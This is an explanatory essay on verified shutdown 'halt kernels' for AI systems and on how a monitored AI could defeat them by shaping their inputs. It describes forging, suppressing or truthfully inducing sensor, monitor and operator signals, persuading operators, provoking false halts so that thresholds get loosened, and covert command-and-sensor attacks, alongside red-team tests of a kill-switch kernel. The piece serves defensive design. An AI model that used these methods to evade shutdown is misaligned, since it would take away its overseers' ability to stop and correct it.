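# Can a verified AI shutdown mechanism rely on signals that the AI can influence?

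## What is a halt kernel, and what does proving it correct leave open?

A halt kernel is a small program that runs separately from a large learned system and whose only job is to stop that system when the kernel's inputs meet a stated condition. The learned system may be an AI agent that writes and runs code, a model that steers a vehicle, or many models working together in a data centre. Nobody can prove much about how such a system will behave, because its behaviour comes from training and follows no written specification. But engineers can write down exactly what a program of a few thousand lines should do and then produce a machine-checked proof that it does so on every possible input, a practice called formal verification. A halt kernel is attractive because only the small program needs this proof. The learned system can remain untrusted, since the proof assumes nothing about its behaviour.

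The kernel receives information through triggering channels. These carry commands from a human operator, sensor readings (such as power draw or network traffic), and judgments from a monitor, a program (often an AI model) that evaluates the untrusted system's conduct. The trigger condition is the test the kernel applies to this information, such as "halt if the power draw exceeds this limit" or "halt if the operator has sent the stop command".

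### The missing premise

A correctness proof for a halt kernel establishes a statement of this form: whenever the trigger condition holds on the inputs, the kernel stops the system within d seconds. The people who rely on the kernel want something else, namely that whenever the system is dangerous, the kernel stops it. Danger does not appear in the proved statement at all. Write C(t) for "the trigger condition holds on the kernel's inputs at time t" and D(t) for "the system is dangerous at time t". Then:

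- Proved: if C(t), the system has stopped by time t + d.
- Missing: if D(t), then C holds at some moment between t and t + e.
- Wanted: if D(t), the system has stopped by time t + e + d.

The wanted line follows from the other two, and the missing line is the harder one to establish. It is a claim about power meters, monitor models and people on a night shift, so it can't be established by proving things about the kernel's code. It can fail because the designers chose a poor trigger condition and the danger takes a form that nobody wrote a test for. It can also fail with a good condition if the inputs don't reflect what the untrusted system is doing, which may be because that system influenced them.

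If C can also hold when D does not, the kernel will produce false halts, which reduce availability, the time the system is allowed to run. If designers respond by making the kernel halt less readily, the missing premise, that C holds whenever D does, becomes less likely to be true.

Control engineers have a standard notation for guarantees that depend on other guarantees. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule of this kind. Leaving out its timing terms, the rule says that if component M₁ guarantees property q assuming p holds, and component M₂ guarantees p with no assumptions, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee q. Let M₁ be the halt kernel, q the statement we want to guarantee, and p the claim that dangerous conduct shows up in the kernel's inputs. M₂ is then everything that produces those inputs. The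 kernel's proof establishes the premise about M₁. The premise about M₂ still requires the sensors, monitors and operators to guarantee p whatever the untrusted system does.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, make the same distinction in certification terms. Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the need that prompted them. A bug-free halt kernel can pass verification and still fail validation.

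### Two ancestors

By 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, but a hostile user who could write programs on such a machine could often take control of its operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a remedy called the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks must be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for analysts to test completely. One Honeywell operating system of the day, with its supporting software, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely.

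A halt kernel inherits these requirements and the exclusions stated in the 1972 study. The reference monitor assumes that the system has positively identified every user, that the machines and terminals are physically secure, and that communications between users and the system are protected. Air Force planners could reasonably leave these matters to guards and cipher equipment. In a halt kernel, however, these are the channels that trigger a shutdown, and the AI that the kernel exists to stop has the most to gain from corrupting them. A halt kernel must also act on reports about things outside the machine, whereas a reference monitor relies on facts inside it, namely which program is requesting which file.

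The Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, is the closer relative. Its best-known description is Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). An advanced, unverified controller runs the machine in normal conditions, while a simple, certified controller stands by. A certified decision module monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller if the machine could leave its safe region before the next check. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with its second steering wheel and set of brakes. A halt kernel is roughly a Simplex system whose fallback is to stop.

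Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of design saved a life. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and his instructor's radio calls had no effect. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need to assume that the pilot was competent or even conscious, but it did need accurate instruments, which he could not interfere with while unconscious.

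That last condition is easy to overlook because the formal definition assumes it. Hobbs and colleagues define the safety mechanism as a function of the machine's state x and the control input that the main controller requests; its output is the input that the machine receives. The guarantee holds for any main controller, but it takes x as given. They warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. The problem is worse when the main controller and the safety mechanism share a source of data. In the drone design of *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), the complex controller and the safety controller receive the same sensor data, so one bad reading can cause errors in both at once.

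The timing problem in Simplex also applies to a halt kernel. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it is already unsafe because braking can't stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that the rules permit from the smaller set of states from which the controller can still keep to the rules. In a halt kernel, D has to become true early enough that a stop e + d seconds later still prevents the harm. An untrusted system that can increase e just by delaying a message can make the stop come too late.

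Researchers have since applied Simplex to learned components. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep-learning controllers and notes that engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each use. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends it to perception, the software that works out from sensor data what surrounds a vehicle. Both papers still deal with machines that have a position and a speed. In earlier Simplex designs, as *S3A* (2012) points out, the physical state of the plant completely determined the switching decision. *S3A* itself also used the timing of tasks on the control computer, to catch intrusions. An AI agent working on a company's code has no position or speed, so somebody has to decide which observable quantities stand in for "dangerous", and the missing premise can fail for any of them.

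### What a proof takes for granted

The microkernel seL4, a minimal operating system core, is a leading example of formal verification. Its proof runs from an abstract specification down to the C code and, on some processors, to the binary that the machine executes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proof depends on. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors must be correct, and some 1,200 lines of start-up code must leave the kernel in the right initial state. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts and be free of tampering. Devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel, a condition that would be important for a halt kernel that takes in data from a network card or a sensor board.

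The seL4 developers reasonably present the list as a strength, since checking a short list of assumptions is far less work than checking many thousands of lines of code. They also say that the proof will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people must validate by other means. They warn that users may expect behaviour which the proved properties do not capture.

No item on the list concerns whether the microkernel's inputs are true, and such an item is hardly necessary for seL4. When a program requests a page of memory, seL4 acts on the request itself, whereas a halt kernel acts on a report of some other fact, and that report may be false. The halt kernel's proof covers all inputs, including false ones. If a meter shows a normal power draw while the real draw is ten times higher, the verified kernel lets the system run, as its specification requires, and the theorem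 still holds.

### A current design

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) describe a working system of this kind in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*. Their company, ARYA Labs, released the preprint and code in June 2026. An AI agent under this kernel cannot take a consequential action, such as calling a protected tool or modifying its own components, until the kernel authorises it.

Dobrin and Chmiel derive four properties that such a control needs. It runs in its own process, and the agent cannot write to its code, settings or stored data. It sits on the only path between the agent and the action, so the agent cannot act without consulting it. It is fail-closed, meaning that a missing, late or unreadable answer counts as a refusal; the agent will not start without the kernel and stops acting if the kernel disappears. Every permitted action also leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can check, signed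 with a key that the kernel does not hold. Dobrin and Chmiel say that none of these security techniques is new, and that their contribution is to combine them, apply the combination to AI agents, and machine-check the fail-closed rule.

The machine-checking used two tools. The theorem prover Z3 confirmed, on a symbolic model, that under the fail-closed configuration a request can pass only if the policy allowed it and no communication error occurred. Kani checked part of the actual program, a function inside a circuit breaker on the agent's side that cuts off requests when the kernel stops responding. The function takes three inputs: the breaker's state (normal, tripped or testing), whether a waiting period has passed, and whether a trial request is already under way. The proof is sound and covers all 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2), but it takes the two yes-or-no inputs as given. Surrounding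 code works them out from a clock and a lock, and the proof does not rule out an agent influencing them. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore list an open problem: they have yet to confirm that an overloaded breaker still registers whether the kernel is reachable. If it does not, an agent might be able to use overload to create a stale "reachable" signal.

The company's own tests found no bypass. The engineers built a replica of the production system and sent it 6,240 adversarial authorisation requests. Of these, 6,038 went to the compiled kernel, which rejected 3,015 forged directives. The engineers then had an escape-seeking agent attempt 1,000 changes through the replica's self-modification mechanism. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the safety-critical core and permitted the other 296, which were harmless. This is fair evidence that the kernel resists the kinds of forgery the engineers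 thought of. The preprint acknowledges that no outside team has been commissioned to attack a live deployment, that the tests did not confirm that permitted changes persisted, and that the adversary's inability to read the operator's signing key was assumed without testing.

The threat model also excludes misuse of that key by its holder. Nothing stops an operator from signing a harmful policy, although third parties with the public key can detect the misuse afterwards. A scheme that requires several people to sign exists only as a prototype. The model also excludes attacks that overload the kernel. The fail-closed rule turns these attacks into an outage, which lets nothing through but also stops work.

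The kill switch is the part most relevant to halting. An operator engages it by setting the agent's permitted level of autonomy to zero. The kernel then refused all 300 further modifications, including 91 harmless ones, and Dobrin and Chmiel conclude that the switch is an absolute halt. That held in the test once someone had engaged the switch. The setting is an operator command, which is one of the triggering channels, and the experiment did not examine how an operator would know when to give it.

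When the kernel decides whether to block a single action, it avoids much of this difficulty because its input is the action itself. *Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a verified layer that works the same way, with a guarantee that holds provided that every effect the AI has on the world passes through the layer. Such a layer can block a listed action without any report about the AI's intentions or its conduct elsewhere. But someone has to specify the harmful actions in advance, and an action that looks harmless by itself can be part of something harmful. A decision to stop the whole system has to rely on evidence other than the action being requested.

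Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, make the strongest claims of this group. They assume an adversary with unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions, and they offer a formal proof that its commands to a vehicle or other critical system will still be acceptable. The proof assumes that the AI and the critical system run on separate devices, that the AI makes no physical attack, and that humans can write adequate safety rules. In its central formula, a rule module turns each command into one that is acceptable in state s, where s comes from sensor readings. The design bars the AI from the sensor ports, but the nine attack paths that Wang and colleagues examine, which range from faulty rules to stolen keys, don't include a sensor that accurately reports a misleading scene.

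### How an AI could shape the signals

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used accident analysis to examine a simple control loop with a human controller and an AI inside the controlled process. They asked how each part of the loop could fail. They argue that an AI that understands its situation and wants to avoid oversight might manipulate the information on the feedback channel, which could make the feedback incorrect, missing or delayed. They list possible failures without estimating how likely they are, but their analysis applies readily to a halt kernel.

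Forging means putting a false message or reading on a channel. Suppressing means keeping a true one from arriving, or delaying it until it is useless. Truthful inducement means that the untrusted system gets a desired report from an intact, accurate channel by changing the world or influencing what gets measured. The table gives an example of each.

| Channel | Forging | Suppressing | Truthful inducement |
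|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | A false power figure enters the meter's data stream | The true figure arrives an hour late | The work moves to machines that the meter does not cover |
| Monitor verdict | A false "no concern" arrives under the monitor's name | An alarm never reaches the kernel | The monitor judges accurately, but only the harmless part of the conduct |
| Operator command | A false "continue" arrives under the operator's name | The stop command does not get through | Accurate but selected reports leave the operator with no reason to halt |

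An AI that talks with its operators can also persuade them, without touching any equipment, that an alarm is false or that a halt would do more damage than the fault. Its argument may be right, which is partly why persuasion is hard to guard against. Any command the operators then give is still a genuine command from an authorised person.

Engineers have good defences against forging. In a digital signature scheme, the sender computes a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. Guessing the private key is impractical. Wang and colleagues calculate that eight billion people, each with a 128-core processor, would need about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years to try every 256-bit key. Dobrin and Chmiel's authorisations also include an expiry time and a number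 that the sender uses only once, which stop an attacker from replaying an old message.

The check establishes that someone with the key signed exactly this message. For example, suppose an employee tells his doctor about back pain he does not have. The doctor examines him in good faith and signs a note excusing him from work. His employer can call the doctor's office to confirm that the doctor wrote the note and that nobody has altered it, but still won't know whether the man's back hurts. A better signature would not help, because the doctor was deceived before signing.

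The AI can still mislead a monitor that signs its verdicts, or an operator who signs a command to continue. Adding a second monitor or operator helps only if the AI cannot mislead both. With physical sensors, the same remedy is to install more of them, and control theory gives an exact limit on how many can be corrupted before the true state can no longer be recovered.

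## How many corrupted sensors can a halt decision withstand?

Suppose a halt kernel reads three thermometers on a machine that must stay below 90 degrees, and the true temperature is 95. An intact thermometer reads about 95, while a corrupted one shows whatever value the untrusted system sets. To keep running, the untrusted system must corrupt all three thermometers if a single high reading triggers a halt, but only one if a halt requires three high readings.

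The first rule is, however, more vulnerable to false halts. When the true temperature is 70 and nothing is wrong, one corrupted thermometer can force a halt under the first rule, while it takes three under the second.

In general, take a rule that halts when k of n sensors read high. If the untrusted system makes m sensors read low during a real emergency, n − m intact ones still read high, and the halt fails once n − m drops below k. Preventing a halt therefore takes n − k + 1 corrupted sensors, and forcing a false one takes k. With three thermometers:

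| High readings needed for a halt (k) | Corrupted sensors needed to prevent a halt | Corrupted sensors needed to force a false halt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The number of corrupted sensors needed to force a false halt and the number needed to block a necessary one always add up to n + 1. Changing the threshold k therefore makes one failure harder to cause and the other easier by the same amount. To withstand q corrupted sensors against both failures, each number must be at least q + 1, so n must be at least 2q + 1. Withstanding one corrupted sensor takes at least three sensors, and withstanding two takes at least five. Sensors that share a data link count as one, because whoever controls the link controls all of them.

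### Sensors on a changing system

The thermometers all measure one quantity. A vehicle or a power grid has a state made up of many quantities that affect one another over time, and each sensor measures only some of them. Control engineers often describe such a system with two linear equations:

- x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)
- y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state and u is the command. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how commands change it. The readings y depend on the state through C. An attacker adds e to the readings, where e is zero for an intact sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one.

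A system is observable if its readings over several time steps, together with the known commands, are consistent with only one possible state. A cart on a track is observable with a position sensor, because successive positions also give its speed. It isn't observable with only a speed sensor, because a cart rolling at one metre per second produces the same readings wherever it started.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that a receiver can always recover the state of an observable system despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the state is still determined after any 2q sensors are removed. Later papers call this property 2q-sparse observability. Equivalently, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors must each give different readings at some time. A difference in temperature appears on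 all three thermometers, so the system can tolerate one corrupted thermometer (3 > 2q allows q = 1), which agrees with the two-out-of-three rule in the table.

The requirement doubles because the designers don't know which q sensors are corrupt. If they did, they could ignore those sensors and would need only the rest to determine the state. Suppose states a and b produce readings that differ on just 2q sensors, which we split into two groups of q. The true state is a, but an attacker makes the first group show what state b would produce. The readings are now consistent with state a and a corrupt first group, but also with state b and a corrupt second group. Both explanations involve q corrupt sensors, so no calculation can choose between them.

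The number of tolerable corruptions is always less than half the number of sensors, and Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all combinations of A and C reach the maximum this allows. The exceptions matter in practice because engineers tend to build sensors that measure one quantity each. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle on a flat surface with eight sensors, two for position and two for velocity on each of two axes. Based on the number of sensors alone, it might tolerate three corruptions. But if an attacker adds a constant to one of the two position sensors on an axis, both remain consistent with the velocity readings and nobody can tell which is right, so the vehicle can't guarantee its position when even one sensor is corrupted.

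Detecting that sensors have been corrupted is easier than recovering the true state. Tan and colleagues note that detecting an attack on q sensors requires only that the state can still be determined after any q sensors are removed. With three thermometers, a kernel can detect up to two corruptions, since the intact thermometer will still disagree with the forged readings. But a kernel that halts on every disagreement lets anyone who controls one thermometer halt the machine.

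### From estimating the state to deciding whether to halt

A halt kernel needs only enough of the state to decide whether to halt. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) covers what that decision requires when some readings are corrupt. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives a safety proof that assumes the true state is known. Other work allows for random errors with a known rate, which doesn't cover an attacker's errors because they have no such rate.

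Al-Eryani's example is a simulated mobile phone network of six cells (the areas that individual antennas serve) arranged in a ring. A learned controller manages the load on the cells. The state is how far each cell's load has moved from its target, on a scale where 1 means overload. A monitor receives six channels of data derived from customers' phones, plus two counters computed inside the base stations. When the state leaves a trigger zone inside the safe limits, the monitor hands control to a verified fallback.

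The preprint has one author and shows no sign of peer review, and its code is not yet public. Its model is linear, and most of its numbers come from this one small ring. The main arguments are short and build on established results, so they deserve more weight than the exact numbers.

Al-Eryani separates three adversaries:

- The truthful adversary owns phones and creates real load with them. Every report is accurate, so no signature check fails.
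- The channel adversary writes arbitrary values on a fixed set of up to q channels and also influences the learned controller. All three of the main theorems concern this adversary.
- The infrastructure adversary changes the system itself, its actuators or what its sensors measure. None of the theorems apply here.

The truthful adversary is the least troublesome, because the monitor still measures the true load. In a separate simulation, the fallback kept the network safe against up to 2 extra phone sessions per period. It failed at 5 because it couldn't shed enough load, even though the monitor had triggered correctly. This result covers only part of truthful inducement, since a model built around a power meter's readings would still not account for work that the AI had moved to unmetered machines.

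Theorem 1 concerns a monitor that intervenes only after the state has left the trigger zone. With noise-free readings and no delay, this monitor keeps the network safe against q corrupted channels if and only if the network is 2q-sparse observable. The "if" half follows from a result by Fawzi and colleagues. Al-Eryani proves the "only if" half by building two trajectories, one safe and one dangerous, that produce the same readings.

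The ring with two counters tolerates one corrupted channel but not two, because one pattern of load across the cells appears on only four of the eight channels. In the simulation, the pattern's leakage onto the other four was less than one part in a trillion. The learned controller pushes the network along this pattern towards overload. The adversary controls two of the four channels and subtracts the pattern from them, while the other two still show it. Two explanations now fit the readings. Either the overload is real and the first two channels have been falsified, or the load is normal and the other two have been. A monitor that never interrupts a safe network therefore can't interrupt this one, and the real load keeps growing.

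The attack in practice requires a learned controller that can produce the hidden pattern and an adversary with a very accurate model of the network. On this ring, the controller needed at least three actuators to produce the pattern. When Al-Eryani added a random 1 per cent error to the adversary's model, the attack became detectable in 92 per cent of trials. With a 0.5 per cent error, it was detectable in 76 per cent. An AI that has operated a system for months may have the data to reduce that error.

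Part of the argument applies beyond linear systems, including to an AI agent on a company's servers. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce records that differ on at most 2q channels, an attacker who controls q of those channels can make them look alike, whatever equations govern the system. The positive half of the argument is harder to apply to such an agent because it needs an accurate model of how the state evolves, and nobody has one.

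### Asking a narrower question

Theorem 2 replaces the full state with the quantity that the safety limit refers to. The monitor can make the right decision if every state consistent with the readings gives the same value for that quantity, even if the states differ in other ways. In the eight-sensor example, one corrupted sensor can make the vehicle's position uncertain but not its velocity, which the intact position sensors also reveal. A kernel could therefore enforce a speed limit reliably even when the vehicle's position is uncertain.

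Tan and colleagues had already proved in 2024 that a condition of this kind is sufficient for safe control. Al-Eryani, who does not cite them, proves that it is also necessary for a monitor of the type in Theorem 1.

How much a narrower limit helps depends on the limit. On the six-cell ring, a limit on a single cell raises the number of tolerable corruptions from one to two, and a limit on total load raises it to three. A limit on three alternating cells leaves it at one. Al-Eryani then tested 32 networks of different shapes. A limit on total load raised the tolerance in 78 per cent of them, but it did not help in any of the four networks arranged as a chain.

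This is a reason to give a halt kernel a trigger condition that many independent sensors can help detect. A quantity chosen because it is easy to protect may have little to do with the danger. For example, a perfectly secure measurement of total power draw doesn't show what the computation is for.

### Halting on the worst plausible state

Theorem 1 applies to monitors that wait until the state has certainly left the trigger zone. A more cautious monitor can list every state consistent with the readings, assuming that up to q channels are corrupt, and halt if any state on the list is outside the zone. Al-Eryani calls this a set-valued monitor. If the true state is on the list, the monitor will halt whenever that state is outside the zone.

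He ran five monitors against the same attack, without measurement noise. A load deviation above 1 counts as overload.

| Monitor | Peak load deviation | Fallback took over | Network stayed safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on one consistent state, which the adversary selects | 52.9 | Never | No, unsafe from step 16 |
| Fits all readings by ordinary least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 | Yes |
| Hands over whenever the consistent states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 | Yes |
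| Set-valued | 0.580 | Step 13 | Yes |
| Set-valued, but using states from the start of its data window | 18.5 | Step 18 | No, unsafe from step 16 |

When the network became unsafe under the first monitor, the monitor's estimate was 65 times too low and still falling. Least squares, which is the current practice according to Al-Eryani, did better than one might expect because it blends all the readings, so the forged ones lowered its estimate without controlling it. That is one favourable result against one attack, and it comes with no guarantee. The last row shows the effect of delay. This monitor used the right rule but applied it to the network's states from several steps earlier without projecting them forward, so the fallback took over more than two steps too late.

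The set-valued monitor stays safe, but the adversary can force it to halt. In the earlier example, where the pattern appears on four channels, the adversary can add the pattern to its own two channels while the network is healthy. An overload is then one of the two explanations consistent with the readings, so the monitor has to halt. No better algorithm avoids this, because an overload could have produced the same readings. Al-Eryani concludes that his design turns a hidden safety failure into a visible loss of availability, but that the adversary can still trigger a halt.

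Safety alone is easy to achieve. Mehmood and colleagues remark that a decision module can achieve it by rejecting everything the advanced controller proposes. Similarly, if a halt kernel is designed on the assumption that every channel may be corrupt, the readings can't rule out any state, so the kernel never lets the system run. Sensors are useful because they allow the kernel to leave a safe system running.

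An AI that wants to keep running can benefit from false halts. Each one gives its operators a reason to raise the limit, or to assume that fewer sensors could be corrupt, and either change makes a real halt easier to prevent.

There is some evidence from hardware that choosing commands that are safe in every plausible state works. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, flew a drone that had to stay inside a square, with two copies of its position and velocity data. They corrupted one copy in four ways: fixing a value, adding noise, scaling it and shifting it. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in every test except the one with added noise. Their filter restored safety each time by choosing a command that was safe for every plausible position. When no such command exists, it orders the drone to stop moving. The tests were limited because the second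 data stream was an exact copy of the first and the team injected the attacks in software, without interfering with a physical sensor.

Listing the plausible states can also take a lot of computation. The straightforward method tries every combination of sensors that might be corrupt, which means 56 combinations for the eight-sensor vehicle with three corruptions, but about ten billion for 50 sensors with ten corruptions. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) seeks a way to find a safe command with less computation. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, where the plausible states fill regions instead of forming a list of points. Both are useful advances, but they make the deciding program more complicated, and a halt kernel has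 to be simple enough to verify.

### How noise eats into the margin

Real sensors are noisy, and noise makes more states plausible. Theorem 3 puts a number on how much noise the set-valued monitor can tolerate before it starts interrupting a safe system. It uses four quantities:

- v̄ is the largest total noise in the readings over the monitor's data window.
- γ is the observability margin, the weakest signal that a one-unit difference in the safety quantity leaves on the readings after the removal of any 2q channels.
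- τ₀ is the level up to which the learned controller should be free to run.
- τ is the higher level at which the monitor intervenes.

Two plausible states can each miss the uncorrupted readings by up to v̄, so their predicted readings can differ by up to 2v̄. Since each unit of difference in the safety quantity leaves a signal of at least γ, the two states can be at most D = 2v̄/γ apart. If the true value is at τ₀, the worst plausible value may be as high as τ₀ + D. The monitor avoids false halts when this stays at or below τ, which gives the condition

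γ ≥ 2v̄ / (τ − τ₀).

On the reference network, γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the gap between τ and τ₀ is 0.10. Noise of 0.03 gives D = 0.06/0.913, or about 0.066, which is less than the gap. Noise of 0.1 gives D of about 0.219, more than twice the gap, so the monitor may halt a network that is well within its limits. D equals the gap when the noise is about 0.046. Safety holds in all these cases provided the noise stays within its bound and no more than q channels are corrupt. If either assumption fails, the true state may be missing from the list.

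The margin also guards against overestimating how many corrupted sensors a network can tolerate, a mistake designers could easily make. Observability is mathematically a yes-or-no property, and the ring's hidden patterns exist because the ring is perfectly symmetrical. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's equations from 400 samples of its output, an error of about 0.14 per cent broke the symmetry in the estimated model, and the yes-or-no test gave a tolerance of three corrupted channels when the correct number was one. In that model, the extra sensors did carry a trace of the hidden pattern, but it was too faint to detect amid real noise. Requiring a margin of at least 0.001 restored the right answer. Anyone who quotes a number of tolerable corruptions should therefore state the margin it assumes.

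### When a few trusted sensors are enough

So far we have assumed that any channel could be corrupted. In the phone network, only the phone channels can be, because an attacker who controls phones can't write to a counter inside a base station. With two trusted counters, the network still tolerates only one corrupted phone channel, as it would without this restriction. When Al-Eryani added a third counter, the network tolerated corruption in all six phone channels.

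The jump is so large because three counters are enough to determine the load on the whole ring by themselves. Once that is true, the monitor can discard every reading from a phone, and it no longer matters how many are false. With two counters the monitor still depends on the phones for part of the picture, and the limit of 2q applies to that part. (The preprint's abstract gives the increase as two to six, because it compares two ways of counting with three counters installed.)

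The placement of the counters matters as well as their number. Two counters in adjacent cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring, though Al-Eryani warns that a different network could reverse this result. He recommends calculating the placement so that every pattern of load is visible to at least one counter.

The result suggests a practical test for a halt kernel. Designers can cross out every channel that the untrusted system might influence and check whether the rest are enough to evaluate the trigger condition. If they are, the crossed-out channels are useful but not necessary. If they aren't, the kernel depends on channels that its adversary can write to. By this test, a monitor that reads only messages from AI agents tolerates no corruption.

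The test relies on someone having sorted the channels correctly, but some channels are only partly trustworthy. For example, a base-station counter can accurately count traffic that an attacker's phones generate. Al-Eryani sketches a version of the theory that allows for degrees of influence. He also assumes that the same channels stay corrupted over time. By his account, an adversary that switches between channels can defeat designs that withstand one that does not.

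### An adversary that also gives the commands

In most work on sensor attacks, the adversary is an outsider who has broken into some of the sensors. An AI that runs a machine is in a stronger position because it also issues the commands. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes a covert attack by an intruder with access to both commands and readings. The intruder adds a command to the official one, uses a model of the plant to calculate the effect on each sensor, and subtracts that effect from the readings. In a linear system the effects of separate commands add together, so with a perfect model the subtraction is exact. The original controller then receives the same readings it would have received without the attack, while the plant does something else.

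*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the system and its ability to read and to disrupt the system's signals. An outside intruder has to acquire all of these, but an untrusted controller can already read the signals it needs for its work and can learn the plant's behaviour by operating it. It mainly lacks a way to alter the readings that the halt kernel receives, so adding sensors helps only if the controller can't alter the readings from at least some of them.

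In a simpler attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back while misusing the plant, which requires no model of it. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence now known as watermarking. The defender adds a small random signal to the commands and checks that the readings respond to it. A recording fails the check because it contains the response to an earlier signal.

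Watermarking is less effective against a covert attack, in which the attacker starts from genuine readings and removes only the effects of its own extra commands. Those readings already contain the response to the random signal, so the check passes if the attacker's model of the plant is accurate. To rule this out, the defender has to know every command that reaches the plant, so that the attacker cannot add any unnoticed.

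As Al-Eryani notes, watermarking requires a monitor that controls an actuation channel as well as reading measurements. A halt kernel would have to add the random signal after the untrusted system's last point of control, and the untrusted system would have to be unable to read or predict it. In a data centre, for example, the kernel might make small random changes to the processors' speed limit and check that the power meter's readings change to match. This would expose a replayed recording, but the kernel would then do more than stop the system, and the engineers would have to verify the extra code.

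## What have other industries learned about safety trips with bad inputs?

Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and fuel depots have had automatic shutdowns for decades. Engineers call such a shutdown a trip, and the logic that determines when it happens is the trip logic. Like a halt kernel, trip logic can work as specified and still fail to act when it should, because its inputs wrongly indicate that the plant is safe. Investigators have documented this problem at an Iranian uranium plant, in American emissions tests and at an English fuel depot.

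### Recorded readings at Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. The centrifuges spin uranium gas at close to a vacuum, and a rise in pressure can break them. They failed so often that the plant had a protection system, which closed valves around a failing machine and released excess gas. Langner (2013) analysed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found that an early version took over the industrial controllers that ran this system.

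According to the security company Symantec, the malware waited about 30 days for the process to settle, then recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The plant's control program, alarm routines and control room screens all kept running, but on the recorded values. Meanwhile the malware shut valves so that gas could flow in but not out. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that the malware closed 330 valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each group. These valves were probably part of the emergency system for isolating a crashing centrifuge.

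Langner explains that accurate readings would have shown dangerously high pressure at the gas inlet and dangerously low pressure at the outlets, which would have automatically closed the main feed valves and raised an alarm. Small pressure controllers could also open an exhaust valve at each stage. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers defeated these controllers by changing the sensors' calibration, so that the controllers treated any pressure as normal. The sensors still responded to the gas, but their signals were converted into the wrong pressures. A halt kernel with its own power meter would have the same weakness if the AI could recalibrate the meter.

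True readings alone would not have saved the centrifuges, because the malware had also stopped the control program's commands from reaching the valves. Sensor data, protection logic and valve commands all passed through the same controller, so an attacker who controlled it could corrupt all three. This evidence comes from the malware's code, and neither Langner nor Symantec could establish whether this attack succeeded.

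In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, which varied the speed of the centrifuges. It suspended the control program, which then stopped updating the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that took its figures from there would have shown the last normal speed, which would have looked right because the normal speed is constant. Many accounts say that this version replayed recorded readings, as the earlier attack did, but Langner found that it didn't.

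In one phase of the attack, the centrifuges slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped up again. Langner thinks experienced staff in the hall would have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound did not pass through the controller, so the malware could not replace it with a recording.

*S3A*, the Simplex variant that also checks task timing, was a response to Stuxnet. Separate trusted hardware measures how long the control program takes to run, and on a test rig it detected changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. This works because simple control programs take nearly the same time on every cycle. An AI agent that writes code one minute and searches documents the next has no fixed timing to compare against.

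### Accurate readings from an unrepresentative test

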